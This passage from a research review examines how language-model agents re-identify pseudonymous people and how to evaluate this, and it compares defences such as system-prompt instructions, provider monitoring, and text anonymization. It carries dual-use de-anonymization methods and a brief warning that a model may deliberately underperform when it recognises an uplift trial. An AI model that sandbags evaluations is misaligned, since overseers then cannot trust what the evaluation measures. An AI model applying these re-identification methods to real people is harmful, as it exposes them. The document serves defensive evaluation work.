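The two curves fit the measurements about equally well. The scaling law gives more alarming forecasts, but the forecasts from both curves are uncertain. When Rocher and colleagues tested the law on other machine-learning methods, its typical error was 10 percentage points for a pool ten times larger than the largest one measured, and 23 points for a pool a thousand times larger. A pool of one million is about 11 times the largest Hacker News pool, so recall of 40% to 60% is plausible at that size. For a pool of 100 million, the typical error gives a range of 15% to 61%.

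The law also assumes that the attacker names someone every time, whereas in these figures the attacker can abstain. Rocher and colleagues note that including confidence scores would take significant further mathematical work.

The rate of decline can vary widely between identification methods. Rocher and colleagues forecast that one face recognition system would pick the right person from a single photograph 62% of the time among all 7.5 billion people then alive. They also forecast that a program that attributes texts to authors would lose most of its accuracy once the pool exceeded a few hundred people. However, the text attribution forecast rests on tests with at most 500 authors, and the 2012 blog study still identified a fifth of authors among 100,000.

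The choice of clues can matter as much as the method. *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (2018) tested whether phone users could be identified from five of their apps. With randomly chosen apps, the success rate fell from 45.9% among one million people to 32.1% among 3.5 million, a much steeper decline than on Hacker News. With apps chosen by a rule designed for the attack, the rate fell only from 96.6% to 92.7%.

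Results are less stable for the most cautious attackers. In the pool-size test, recall at 99% precision with 89,000 candidates was 33.0%, compared with 45.1% in the main experiment. The study does not explain the difference, but at that precision the attacker can make only three or four mistakes, so a few high-confidence errors could force a much stricter cut-off.

### How the test accounts differ from real targets

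People who openly link their accounts to their real names, as in the Hacker News test, are probably easier to find than people who hide. Splitting one person's history avoids that problem, but the two halves are naturally alike because the person was not trying to keep them apart. By contrast, someone who opens a second account to discuss an illness or an employer may avoid every subject that appears on the first. The selection of users also helped the attacker. The film test excluded anyone who had not mentioned at least one film in both places, and the test over time excluded anyone with fewer than 200 comments or less than three years of activity.

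The models may also have seen some of these posts in training. Lermen and colleagues think Hacker News and Reddit are probably in the training data but LinkedIn profiles are not. They argue that memory cannot explain all the results, because more reasoning improved them. On Hacker News, however, more reasoning clearly helped only at 99% precision, where it raised recall from 36.0% to 45.1%. At 90% precision it made no real difference. Desai and colleagues also later found that extra reasoning helps models name authors from memory, which weakens the argument further.

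If memory did contribute, the method would work less well on a private forum or leaked database that the models had never seen. It could still work on much of the public web, where most pseudonymous accounts are.

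## What to measure and how

To score an attack, a tester needs to know the person's real identity. Testers don't have this for truly anonymous people, and finding it would mean attacking someone without their consent. Tests therefore mostly use people whose identities someone already knows, and these people differ from those an attacker would target.

### Finding people with known identities

Researchers have mainly used four kinds of test material.

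| Test material | Likely error in recall | Ethical cost | Could the model have seen the answers in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly linked accounts with the links removed | Too high, because the owners never hid | Low for the owners, but the finished test set is sensitive | Yes, including the original link |
| One person's history split in two | Too high, because the halves are alike | Low, because a match names nobody | Yes, if the posts are old |
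| Artificial interviews based on real people | Mostly too high, because everyone has public pages | Moderate, because real people appear to say things they never said | Not the interviews, but the facts behind them |
| Consenting volunteers | Unclear, because people with the most to hide stay away | Lowest, though friends and relatives have not consented | No, if the material is new |

When a test uses linked accounts, the result also depends on what the tester removes. Lermen and colleagues deleted direct identifiers and replaced the names of projects the person had founded with general descriptions, but kept employers, local cafés and colleagues' names. Someone trying to hide might have left those out too, so keeping them could overstate how well a system identifies such people. Removing too much understates how well it identifies careless anonymous users, who do leave such clues.

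Artificial interviews raise a similar problem. Wen and Li told a model to write interviews that included as many of each person's facts as it could without spoiling the conversation. The model stated 31% of the facts outright and hinted at another 22%. Human evaluators could not tell the interviews from real ones, which suggests that the tone is realistic, but real interviewees may reveal less. The interviews also lack the person's own writing style, so tests that use them would understate how well an attack that relies on style works.

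Volunteers can confirm whether an identification is right and say how much it would hurt them, but there are usually few of them. Of the six researchers who contributed their own peer reviews to Desai and colleagues' study, two wrote all 132 meta-reviews, in which a senior reviewer sums up other people's reviews. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of the ordinary reviews but only 31% of the meta-reviews, so a different mix of volunteers could have changed the overall result considerably.

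The best test material is a set of truly anonymous documents whose holder already knows the correct identities and scores the system's answers. The tests on ICML conference reviews and Swiss court rulings worked this way, but few institutions will cooperate.

Material that researchers have already re-identified can be used to test a defence, as *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) does with 53 transcripts from Anthropic's published interviews. These transcripts can't be used to estimate recall, because the set leaves out everyone whom earlier attacks failed to find. For the AOL search logs, which have no answer key, Ko and colleagues report only the number of names they could corroborate, because they don't know how many users were identifiable.

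### Keeping the answers out of the training data

A model may recognise a columnist because it learned her style from her old columns. That is a real threat, and a test should count it. But if the test text itself was in the training data with her name on it, the test measures only whether the model memorised the answer.

Testers can avoid this by using texts that were never public or that appeared after the model's release. Desai and colleagues treat public texts as completely safe only if they were posted after the release, because a developer's stated knowledge cutoff generally covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and later stages may use newer text. By that standard, 8% of their public texts were too old for GPT-6.1 Sol and 23% for Gemini 4 Argon. Testers therefore need newer public texts for each new model.

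Much new text is now written by AI. A detector classified 770 of the 1,559 public journal reviews in the study as AI-generated, and the models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of those. Excluding them raised Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy from 15% to 28%. A tester who included them would have greatly underestimated the risk to reviewers who write their own reviews.

If a test uses accounts that their owners publicly linked to their identities, the model may have memorised the link that the tester removed. The tester can check for this by giving the model only the username and asking who owns the account. If the model can answer, the tester should drop that account, since a real target would not have published the link.

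### Precision when few people have a match

Precision falls with the base rate, and Lermen and colleagues give a formula that shows by how much:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the base rate, T is recall, and M is the share of people with a match for whom the attacker names someone else. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of people without a match for whom the attacker names anyone at all.

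Suppose T is 0.50, M is 0.02 and F is 0.01, and the attacker tries a million accounts.

| Base rate | Correct names | Wrong names for people with a match | Wrong names for people without one | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 96% |
| 10% | 50,000 | 2,000 | 9,000 | 82% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 200 | 9,900 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 50 | 2 | 9,999 | 0.5% |

The attacker's method is equally good in every row, but as matches become rarer, a 1% false-alarm rate produces far more wrong names than there are people to find.

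The attacker can restore precision by abstaining more often. Suppose a stricter confidence cut-off lowers T to 0.30, M to 0.005 and F to 0.0002. At a base rate of 1%, the attacker gets 3,000 names right and 248 wrong, so precision rises from 33% to 92%, but two-fifths of the correct identifications are lost. At a base rate of 0.01%, precision is still only 13%, and the attacker would need an even stricter cut-off. Abstaining more often helps only if the model's more confident answers are more likely to be correct. If a stricter cut-off halved T, M and F alike, precision would not change.

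T and M depend only on people with a match, and F only on people without one. A tester can therefore measure the three rates once and calculate precision for any base rate. This does not work for a method that ranks proposed matches against one another, like the tournament in the Reddit test, because each result then depends on who else is in the batch.

Very low base rates require very large tests. Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method without the tournament would find at least 9% of the people who have one, at 90% precision. They measured false alarms on about 5,000 accounts without a match. A single false alarm among those, a rate of 0.02%, would cut precision to about 4%, so there must have been none at the cut-off they used.

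But an event that never happens in 5,000 trials could still have a true rate of up to about 3 in 5,000, by a common statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, precision would be 1.5%. Keeping precision at 90% would require a false-alarm rate of at most one in a million, and confirming that would take tests on about three million accounts that have no match. The researchers note that the estimates vary widely when matches are rare.

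### Cost, time and wrong names

The cost per correct identification is more informative than the cost per attempt, which studies usually report. Lermen and colleagues' web-search agent cost $1 to $4 per profile and correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, so each correct name cost between $1.50 and $6. Among Reddit users who discussed their careers, it identified only nine of 36, so at the same price per profile, each correct name would cost $4 to $16.

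If someone also has to check every name, the cost is:

cost per correct identification = cost per attempt / (π × T) + cost per check / precision

Suppose an attempt costs $2 and a check costs $30, with the same T, M and F as in the table. If everyone has a match, each confirmed identification costs about $35. At a base rate of 1% it costs about $490, and at 0.01% about $46,000. An attack that costs a few dollars per profile can therefore be expensive if most of the people it is used on can't be found.

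Testers should also report the time taken per correct identification. In Wen and Li's test, GPT-5.6 Terra without extended reasoning and GPT-5 Mini with a high reasoning setting each identified about 39% of the interviewees. Terra took an average of 13 seconds per interview and GPT-5 Mini took 127 seconds. That is about half a minute per correct identification for Terra and five and a half minutes for GPT-5 Mini.

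An attack can also harm people unconnected to the material by wrongly naming them. Wen and Li sort answers into four groups: the correct name, a wrong name, a vague description such as "a historian at a major university", and no attempt. A plain accuracy score treats the last three as equally bad, although only a wrong name points to an innocent person. At 33% precision, the attacker names two wrong people for every right one.

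Testers should also count how many different people the model wrongly names. The risk to a hundred strangers named once each differs from the risk to one well-known columnist named a hundred times. How well a wrongly named person fits the clues matters too, because a close fit is more likely to convince whoever checks the name.

### Pool size, search and repeated runs

Recall falls as the candidate pool grows, so recall at one pool size is a poor guide to recall in larger pools. Testers should measure recall at several sizes, each about ten times the last. Lermen and colleagues kept the correct account in every pool, drew the smaller pools from the larger ones, and repeated the random selection several times, which makes differences between sizes less likely to be due to chance.

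When an agent searches the open web, testers can't count the possible matches, but they can record whether the right person ever appeared in its search results. This distinguishes failing to find someone from failing to recognise them. Testers also need to run the same material with and without search, and to block pages that contain the answer. Search results change over time, so testers should save them if they want to compare models released months apart.

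Text length also matters. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of short stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words, although each group had only about 30 stories.

One run may be enough to estimate an overall rate. When Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the same Reddit comments, its accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. The answers to individual comments varied more, so counting a success in any of five attempts will give a higher figure, and a tester who counts this way should say so.

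### Choosing what to compare the model with

"Uplift" has no agreed meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that a RAND paper uses the word for any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for help with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. A privacy test needs three separate comparisons.

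Comparing the model with the best non-AI tool shows whether AI adds anything to existing software. The tool should get the same information as the model, be tuned as carefully and be equally free to abstain. Ko and colleagues' repeat of the Netflix attack came closer to this standard than the Hacker News test did.

Comparing AI with a skilled human better shows whether it makes new identifications possible or only makes identification easier, though a time limit can leave this unclear, as it did with the private investigators. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked participants to record their best guess at regular intervals. If investigators did the same, a tester could see how many hours they needed to match the agent.

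The third comparison, with the previous model, measures what a new release changes. Used alone, it can hide a large increase that builds up over several releases. If the share of people identified rises by 5 percentage points with each of six releases, no single step looks alarming, but the total gain is 30 points. Testers should therefore also compare each release with the same old model.

Wen and Li call the progress from GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, to GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, a "qualitative shift". On a sample of 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini identified 42% of the speakers and Terra identified 95%. Both figures are high because the sample contained only interviews whose speakers at least one model had already identified. Part of the gap comes from GPT-4.1 Mini being a small model that does not reason at length, rather than from 15 months of progress. Terra still identified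 86% without extended reasoning.

How much the AI helps also depends on who is using it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends reporting uplift separately for users with different levels of skill. It notes that states may gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much, but that a small gain by a state may matter more.

### Lessons from human trials in biology

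Biosecurity researchers measure uplift by giving AI to some people and withholding it from others. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Participants spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers registered their main measures in advance, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

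Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. But the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

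Re-identification is closer to Zhang and colleagues' tasks because it needs no manual skill and an agent can do all of it. A privacy trial should therefore test the model alone as well as people using it, or the trial may understate what an attacker could do.

Random assignment, preregistered analysis and blind grading all apply directly to re-identification tests. So does scoring intermediate steps, because a model that finds the right city and employer has made progress even if it never finds the name. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that scoring these steps is worthwhile, because so few people in either group finished that the main result could not show a modest benefit.

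Keeping the comparison group from using AI is difficult. Hong and colleagues blocked it on participants' laptops and the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet-only group still reported using it occasionally to help them study. Zhang and colleagues had their comparison group avoid Google's AI summaries. Professional investigators now use AI in their ordinary work, so a privacy trial has to forbid it or record how much they use it.

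*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also lists model updates during a study as a threat to the results. Zhang and colleagues added a new model halfway through their study because it had just come out, although only 11% of participants used it.

Small trials can detect only large effects. In an Anthropic trial summarized by the Future of Life Institute, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The summary lists no such trial for the six other companies it covers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests at least 100 people in the AI group as a starting point if about 1% are likely to succeed. With 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

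Privacy trials can collect more data from fewer people, because a participant can attempt several identifications in a day. Each person can do half of them with AI and half without, which reduces the effect of differences in skill. Zhang and colleagues did this with ten of their participants. No participant should receive the same target twice, and the targets must have consented, because participants may identify them.

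Letting outsiders repeat the work is harder. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) criticises expert uplift trials in biology because they follow no common standard and nobody can replicate them independently. Privacy researchers have good reason to withhold their data, since publishing it could expose the people in it. Wen and Li have not released their interviews and answers, but they are designing a service that would let other researchers run tests on this data under controlled access.

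### Separating refusals from ability

A model may fail to name someone because it refuses, lacks evidence, or searches and finds nobody. Suppose a model refuses to work on 60 of 100 interviews and correctly identifies 30 of the other 40 speakers. Counting refusals as failures gives a score of 30%, while leaving them out gives 75%. Neither figure shows how many speakers the model could identify if it tried every interview, because the 60 it refused may be easier or harder than the rest.

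The distinction between refusal and inability matters because a model that refuses in one setting can answer in another. Fable 5.2 refused far more often in Anthropic's coding tool than through the API, although its knowledge was the same in both. An attacker may also reword the request or use a model without safeguards.

Several studies have mixed refusals with failed attempts. Zhang and colleagues gave refusals a score of zero in one of their tests of models working alone. Lermen and colleagues report 22 "refusals or abstentions" among the 33 scientists in their interview test, so readers can't tell how many of those 22 the agent tried to identify. In their test of split Reddit histories, they dropped 83 users because the model refused to summarise posts it classed as inappropriate. That is too few to change the result much, but people who write such posts may have particularly strong reasons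 to stay anonymous.

A missing name is also not always a sign of caution about privacy. In Desai and colleagues' study, Fable 5.2 gave 162 answers in which it declined in writing to name the author or concluded that the author was "anonymous". Only 50 of these mentioned privacy or the danger of naming the wrong person.

A developer should first measure the system's ability to identify people with safeguards switched off, and then count refusals in the version that the public will use. Outside testers who can't switch off the safeguards can try several wordings of each request and report the result for each. Both should inspect the agent's searches as well as its answer, because it may identify a person and then withhold the name.

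A model may also hold back without saying so. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a model may underperform in an uplift trial if it recognises the trial, so the test material should look like ordinary work.

### A test for each kind of attack

The following plan has one task for each of the seven kinds of attack. Every test should include people the attacker can't find, so the tester can measure false alarms.

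| Attack | Task | Comparator | Main score | Result that would show real amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing redactions | Name volunteers hidden by black bars in memos about events they attended | A program that checks the spacing against a national list of names | Redactions solved at 90% precision | The agent solves many that the program narrows only to hundreds of names |
| Seeing through blurs and pixelation | Match filtered photographs of volunteers to a gallery of 10,000 faces | Recognition software trained on filtered faces | People found when 1 in 100,000 pairs of strangers match | The model finds clearly more people than the software |
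| Locating photographs | Locate volunteers' new photographs after removing the metadata | Expert and inexperienced people with web access | Share within 564 metres, and how many residents still fit | Inexperienced people with AI do as well as the experts |
| Linking records | Find people in a table from a few inaccurate facts | A well-tuned version of the Netflix attack | Recall at 90% precision for each number of facts | The agent does better with very few facts, or equally well without a specialist |
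| Recognising a writer | Name the author of one unpublished text without search | A style-comparison program with writing samples from 1,000 candidates | Correct names, by how much the author has published | The model does as well without the samples, even for little-known authors |
| Searching the web | Identify volunteers from redacted interviews | Professional investigators | Recall at 90% precision, and cost per correct name | The agent finds people the investigators miss, or as many at a tenth of the cost |
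| Matching accounts in bulk | Link old and new accounts in pools of 10,000, 100,000 and a million | Style comparison and ordinary text search | Recall at 99% precision for each pool size | The model still links many people in the largest pool, where the older tools link almost none |

Some of these tests need controls. The redaction test should include a few files with the text still under the bars and score them separately, since anyone can copy that text. In the image test, some faces should be under solid black boxes. A model that still identifies those people must be using their clothes or the background. The linkage test should include a coarse version of its table, in which many people share every detail, so any confident match is unjustified. Testers should also give the agent an ordinary analysis task on the same tables, because Ko and colleagues found that some models link people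 without being asked.

Few volunteers have a second account they would reveal, so the bulk test must rely mainly on split histories. Even a hundred real pairs would help correct the result. If a method links 60% of the split histories but only 20% of the real pairs at the same precision, the split histories overstate recall by a factor of three.

Suppose a tester runs the web-search test with 300 volunteers, of whom 200 have public pages that match their interviews and 100 have none. The agent correctly identifies 90 of the 200 and names the wrong person for six. It also names someone for two of the other 100. T is 45%, M is 3% and F is 2%, and precision is 90/98, or 92%. At $2 per interview, the agent costs $600, or $6.67 per correct identification.

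Investigators work on 60 of the same interviews, chosen at random, including 40 from people with public pages. They spend four hours on each interview at $72 an hour and correctly identify 20 people, half of the 40 they could have found. This costs $17,280, or $864 per correct identification. The agent finds about the same share of people at less than a hundredth of the cost, so it lets an attacker target more people but doesn't show more skill than the investigators.

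The tester still can't say how reliable the agent would be on a wider population. If only 10% of targets had public pages, the measured rates would give a precision of 68%. But two false alarms among 100 people who can't be found are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.2% to 7%, which puts precision between 40% and 90%. With 2,000 such people and the same 2% rate, the range from this source of error would narrow to between 62% and 74%.

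## Refusals, monitoring and stronger anonymization

Researchers test a defence by running the same attack with and without it. Defences can act on the model, by making it refuse or letting its provider watch for misuse, or on the text, by changing identifying details before publication.

### Telling a model not to identify people

Wen and Li tried the simplest defence on the model's side. They used the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's request, to tell the model not to identify anyone. They tested this on the 143 artificial interviews whose speakers at least one model had already named. Averaged over 12 configurations, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than they got from any change to the text. The effect differed greatly between models.

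| Model | Correct without the instruction | Correct with it | Name still appeared in search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, extended reasoning | 95.1% | 0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 67% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 61.5% | 58.0% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 57% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's searches turned up the speaker's name more than three times as often as GPT-5.6 Terra's, even though the two models' answers protected people equally well.

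Across all configurations, 989 of 1,716 answers withheld a name. In 37% of those cases the agent had retrieved the right name, and 58% of the answers still described the person. One answer left out the name but gave the speaker's field, two institutions and an unusual type of post, which would be enough for someone else to search for the speaker. In another case, the agent used the speaker's real name in two of its eight searches, received eight pages that named the speaker, then returned an empty answer.

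Testers need to read the agent's search record as well as its answer, because a user may be able to see the searches and the search company receives any name the agent types. People who build an application on a model usually write its system prompt, so an attacker who builds one can leave out any instruction against identifying people.

The instruction changed how the agents searched. The speaker's name appeared in the results of 43.8% of runs, down from 76.6%. However, 727 answers named someone, and nearly half of these gave only wrong names. Almost all the wrong answers came from GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick.

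### What models refuse without being told

Some chatbots refuse obvious requests to identify or locate someone, even without a special instruction to do so. *Dear chatbots, don't fuel data broker-driven doxxing*, by the US privacy group EPIC, reports that Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all declined to give out a home address, at least at first, while Grok had reportedly provided one. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* describes a request to identify the owner of a profile on the gaming platform Steam. GPT-5 Pro and Claude refused, while DeepSeek and the agent Manus searched but found nothing useful.

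These checks were informal, and refusals were rarer in larger experiments. Ko and colleagues built tables of customers and anonymous reviewers. No agent refused to do an ordinary analysis of them, and Claude 4.5 almost never refused even when asked to link people. GPT-5 refused more often when asked for a named customer's record, but at most 25% of the time, and it reached that rate for only one of three kinds of clue.

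*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) studied a wider range of requests. The researchers typed 55 plainly worded surveillance requests into ChatGPT's public website, without logging in, and read every response. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 (60%). It helped with six of the seven requests about physical systems such as camera networks, but only two of the seven about automated monitoring. The study reports that ChatGPT helped with 12 of 17 requests about profiling, locating or unmasking individuals, though that count includes some requests with disguised wording.

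A response could also help with part of a request and refuse the rest. When asked about classifying people by their politics, ChatGPT described suitable methods but then declined to write the program.

The researchers chose the requests to cover many kinds of surveillance, so the 60% does not estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Some of the requests also have lawful uses, such as planning cameras for a city. The study tested whether ChatGPT would explain a method, not whether it would find a particular person. The website did not show which model version answered, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

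### What monitoring can and cannot reach

A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for patterns across an account's whole history. A single request to summarise a forum profile looks innocent, but thousands of them followed by comparisons with a staff list look suspicious, and the company can suspend the account. Hussain cites a case from February 2025, when OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China. The users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a tool for spotting human rights protests on social media.

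Harmful requests can resemble ordinary summarizing and searching, so monitoring will miss some attacks and flag some innocent users. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10 million accounts belong to attackers. If a monitor flags 90 of those and one in 1,000 of the rest, it would flag about 10,000 innocent accounts. Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts would belong to attackers, so staff would have to review flagged accounts before banning anyone. Monitoring should work best against bulk attacks, which leave the most evidence, and less well against a stalker looking for one person, who may send only a few requests.

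None of this applies to an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run it without the developer seeing the requests. Lermen and colleagues note that users can also remove the model's safeguards. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five most accurate configurations in Wen and Li's main test.

An agent built on a downloaded model still depends on other companies' services. A search company can see the agent's queries, and a website can limit how quickly anyone downloads profiles. Lermen and colleagues consider restricted data access the most effective short-term measure, but it cannot retrieve data that attackers have already copied or erase what a model learned in training.

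### Four ways to change the text

Changing the text before publication protects against every model, including those nobody monitors. Suppose an interview contains the sentence "After my doctorate in Bergen I studied how seals hear, and now I look after eleven of them at a small aquarium." Wen and Li tested four main ways to protect the speaker.

| Defence | What the sentence might become |
|---|---|
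| Entity masking | After my doctorate in [place] I studied how seals hear, and now I look after eleven of them at a small aquarium. |
| Masking and paraphrase | I researched seals' hearing once I had finished my doctorate in [place], and today I care for eleven seals at a small aquarium. |
| False details | After my doctorate in Porto I studied how otters hear, and now I look after eleven of them at a small zoo. |
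| Attack-guided removal | After my doctorate in Bergen I [removed], and now I look after [removed] at a small aquarium. |

The usual practice is entity masking, in which a program finds and masks the names of people, places and organisations. It leaves a phrase like "how seals hear" untouched, although that may be the most identifying phrase in the sentence.

Attack-guided removal starts with the text that attackers used to identify people. Wen and Li had a model read the records of earlier attacks and mark the phrases that exposed each speaker. They then trained a much smaller model on these marks so that it could mark such phrases in a new interview without anyone having to attack the interview first.

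| Defence | Mean accuracy of the attack | Most successful model | Share of text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 97.2% | 0% |
| Entity masking | 62.0% | 85.3% | 0.42% |
| Masking and paraphrase | 45.9% | 65.7% | 1.50% |
| False details | 34.2% | 56.6% | 0.85% |
| Attack-guided removal | 35.1% | 55.9% | 2.64% |

The mean includes some weak models that a serious attacker would not choose, so the most successful model is a better guide to the danger. It identified more than half of the speakers under every defence.

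An attacker could also run several models. With false details, at least one model identified 99 of the 143 speakers, or 69%, compared with 56.6% for the best single model. For entity masking, Wen and Li give the same figure, 85.3%, for Kimi K3 alone and for all the models together. Both figures can be right only if Kimi K3 identified every speaker that any other model did, so the true combined figure may be higher.

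False details gave the lowest mean, but Wen and Li's program selected what to falsify from a list of each speaker's publicly known facts, which a data holder may not have. Attack-guided removal did almost as well using the interview alone. It found only about half of the text that the larger model had marked, so a better version might protect more people.

Every method makes the interview less useful, though Wen and Li measured only how much text changed. Masking loses little, but paraphrasing loses the speaker's own words, which matter to anyone studying how people talk. Removal may delete information a researcher wants, such as what the speaker works on.

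False details are worse in one respect, because readers can't tell which statements are untrue. They might also lead an attacker to someone who happens to match them, such as a real otter researcher in Porto. They don't always prevent identification, either. Several models that reason at length detected contradictions, treated them as transcription errors and kept the right name.

### Language models as anonymizers

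A language model can also anonymize a text by rewriting it. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, released in May 2026, introduced AURA, a system that rewrites interviews in stages. A model with web search first lists the kinds of detail that could identify the particular speaker, in addition to eight standard kinds such as age and occupation. Another model rewrites the interview repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details. AURA then compares the result with the original to find which phrases changed, writes several new versions of only those phrases, and chooses the version that reveals least. If versions tie, it chooses the most useful one.

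The researchers tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's published interviews that an earlier attack had matched to people. Three models with web search then tried to identify the speakers again, and none refused. To measure usefulness, the researchers checked 4,758 pairs, each linking a fact about a speaker to something the speaker said. For example, one pair links a speaker's job as an aquarium biologist to the speaker's distrust of AI for statistics.

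| Method | Speakers identified, of 53 | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Entity masking | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Earlier repeated-rewriting method | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard details | 3–14 | 73–75% |
| AURA, details chosen for each speaker | 0–7 | 72–76% |

The detailed instruction protected people less than the short one, probably because it also told the model what to preserve. AURA improved privacy mainly by choosing the details separately for each speaker, with almost no loss of usefulness. It worked about equally well with open-weight models, so a data holder could run it without sending interviews to an outside company.

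Because the sample was small, the true identification rate could be up to about 3 in 53, or 6%, even where an attacker identified nobody. A future model might also identify people whom these three could not.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. In the version that the researchers tested, a program replaces words at random. For any two original words, the chances of producing a given replacement can differ by a factor of at most:

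e^ε

A smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 10, the attackers identified nobody, but none of the 4,758 pairs survived. The factor at that setting is still about 22,000, which is a weak guarantee, so the practical protection came from destroying the content. With ε = 140, 59.3% of the pairs survived and the attackers identified between 4 and 10 speakers. AURA gives no guarantee but did better on both counts.

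RedacBench, a test by Jeon and colleagues, shows a similar conflict in two of its 11 models. It uses 514 emails and student essays, each with a policy stating what to hide, and counts how many sensitive facts a reader could still infer and how many harmless ones remain.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4: sensitive facts removed | Other facts kept | GPT-5 mini: sensitive facts removed | Other facts kept |
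|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 44.6% | 78.3% | 41.8% | 75.8% |
| One rewrite | 59.5% | 68.6% | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| Two rewrites | 68.5% | 55.8% | 80.9% | 37.6% |

The best removal rate in the study was 80.9%, but reaching it also removed almost two-thirds of the harmless facts. Even at that rate, if a text has five sensitive facts and a model removes each one independently, the chance that it removes all five is only 0.809⁵, or 35%.

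Repeated rewriting can partly make up for a weaker model. GPT-4.1 mini with seven rewrites slightly outperformed GPT-5 with two. Redacting a text piece by piece is harder, because a remark may become revealing only when combined with a later one. When GPT-4.1 nano received texts in pieces, its removal rate fell from 64.1% to 55.2%. Rewriting can also introduce errors. About 3% of the statements in GPT-4.1's rewritten texts had no basis in the originals.

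RedacBench covers secrets of all kinds, including business plans, so its scores do not directly measure how many people were identified. Facts that survive redaction also differ in how identifying they are, since one may be enough to identify someone while ten others may fit thousands of people.

### Two studies of medical notes

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether removing identifiers protects patients. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a standard program to remove the identifiers listed in US health law from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients from a New York hospital. They then trained a small language model on most of the notes to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note.

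For each remaining patient, the simulated attacker looked up everyone in the hospital's database who matched the predictions and picked one at random. The chance of success is:

chance that the right patient is in the group × 1 / size of the group

For example, if the group includes the right patient 34% of the time and contains 100 people, the chance of identifying the patient is 0.34%. That was the highest risk the researchers found, about 37 times the best result from always guessing the most common answers.

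On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the model scored 58.6 at predicting a patient's home borough from the diagnosis alone, 78.4 from the de-identified note and 82.8 from the original note. Removing the identifiers therefore hid little of what the note revealed about where the patient lived.

The attacker in this study had great advantages, including a complete patient database and many notes with known answers to learn from. The researchers multiply their rate by the US urban population to warn that more than 800,000 people could be exposed. This estimate assumes the risk stays the same in a far larger database, where many more people would match each set of predictions.

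The other study, by a team in Erlangen, found almost no leakage. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, ran 13 programs that detect identifiers and replaced everything any of them flagged, apart from dates. In 400 German hospital discharge letters, the programs together missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person. Maier (2026), in a post with the same title, concluded that with enough detectors, pseudonymizing clinical text "has become very safe".

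Combining detectors helps because they miss different things. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in another set of nursing notes, where dictionary-based tools found 97%. If their mistakes were unrelated, using both would miss 0.61 × 0.03, or about 2%, of the names. But combining detectors also alters more harmless words. The 13 detectors altered about 13% of them in the discharge letters and 38% in a collection of company emails.

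The emails were a fairer test of the attack. Without protection, matching the words around people's names linked the right person across messages 72% of the time. After replacement, this fell to 0.9%, or 3.9% if the attacker trained on labelled examples. When the researchers replaced only what at least two detectors flagged, the number of exposed names rose from 152 to 1,816, and the attack's success rate rose from 0.9% to 5.1%. Most of the remaining risk therefore came from names the detectors missed.

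The evidence from the letters is weaker. The researchers had inserted invented names into letters that were already de-identified, and their attack found the right person only 2.7% of the time even before they replaced those names. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the low figures afterwards reflect the letters more than the protection. 9.5% of the letters still contained something that should have been removed, counting places, organisations and other identifiers as well as names.

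When a language model had to pick the right person in a court judgment from ten names, it succeeded 11% of the time if invented names replaced the real ones in the text and 34% if blank placeholders did. The invented names probably interfered with the model's recall of the case. But an attacker can get the higher rate by turning the invented names into placeholders.

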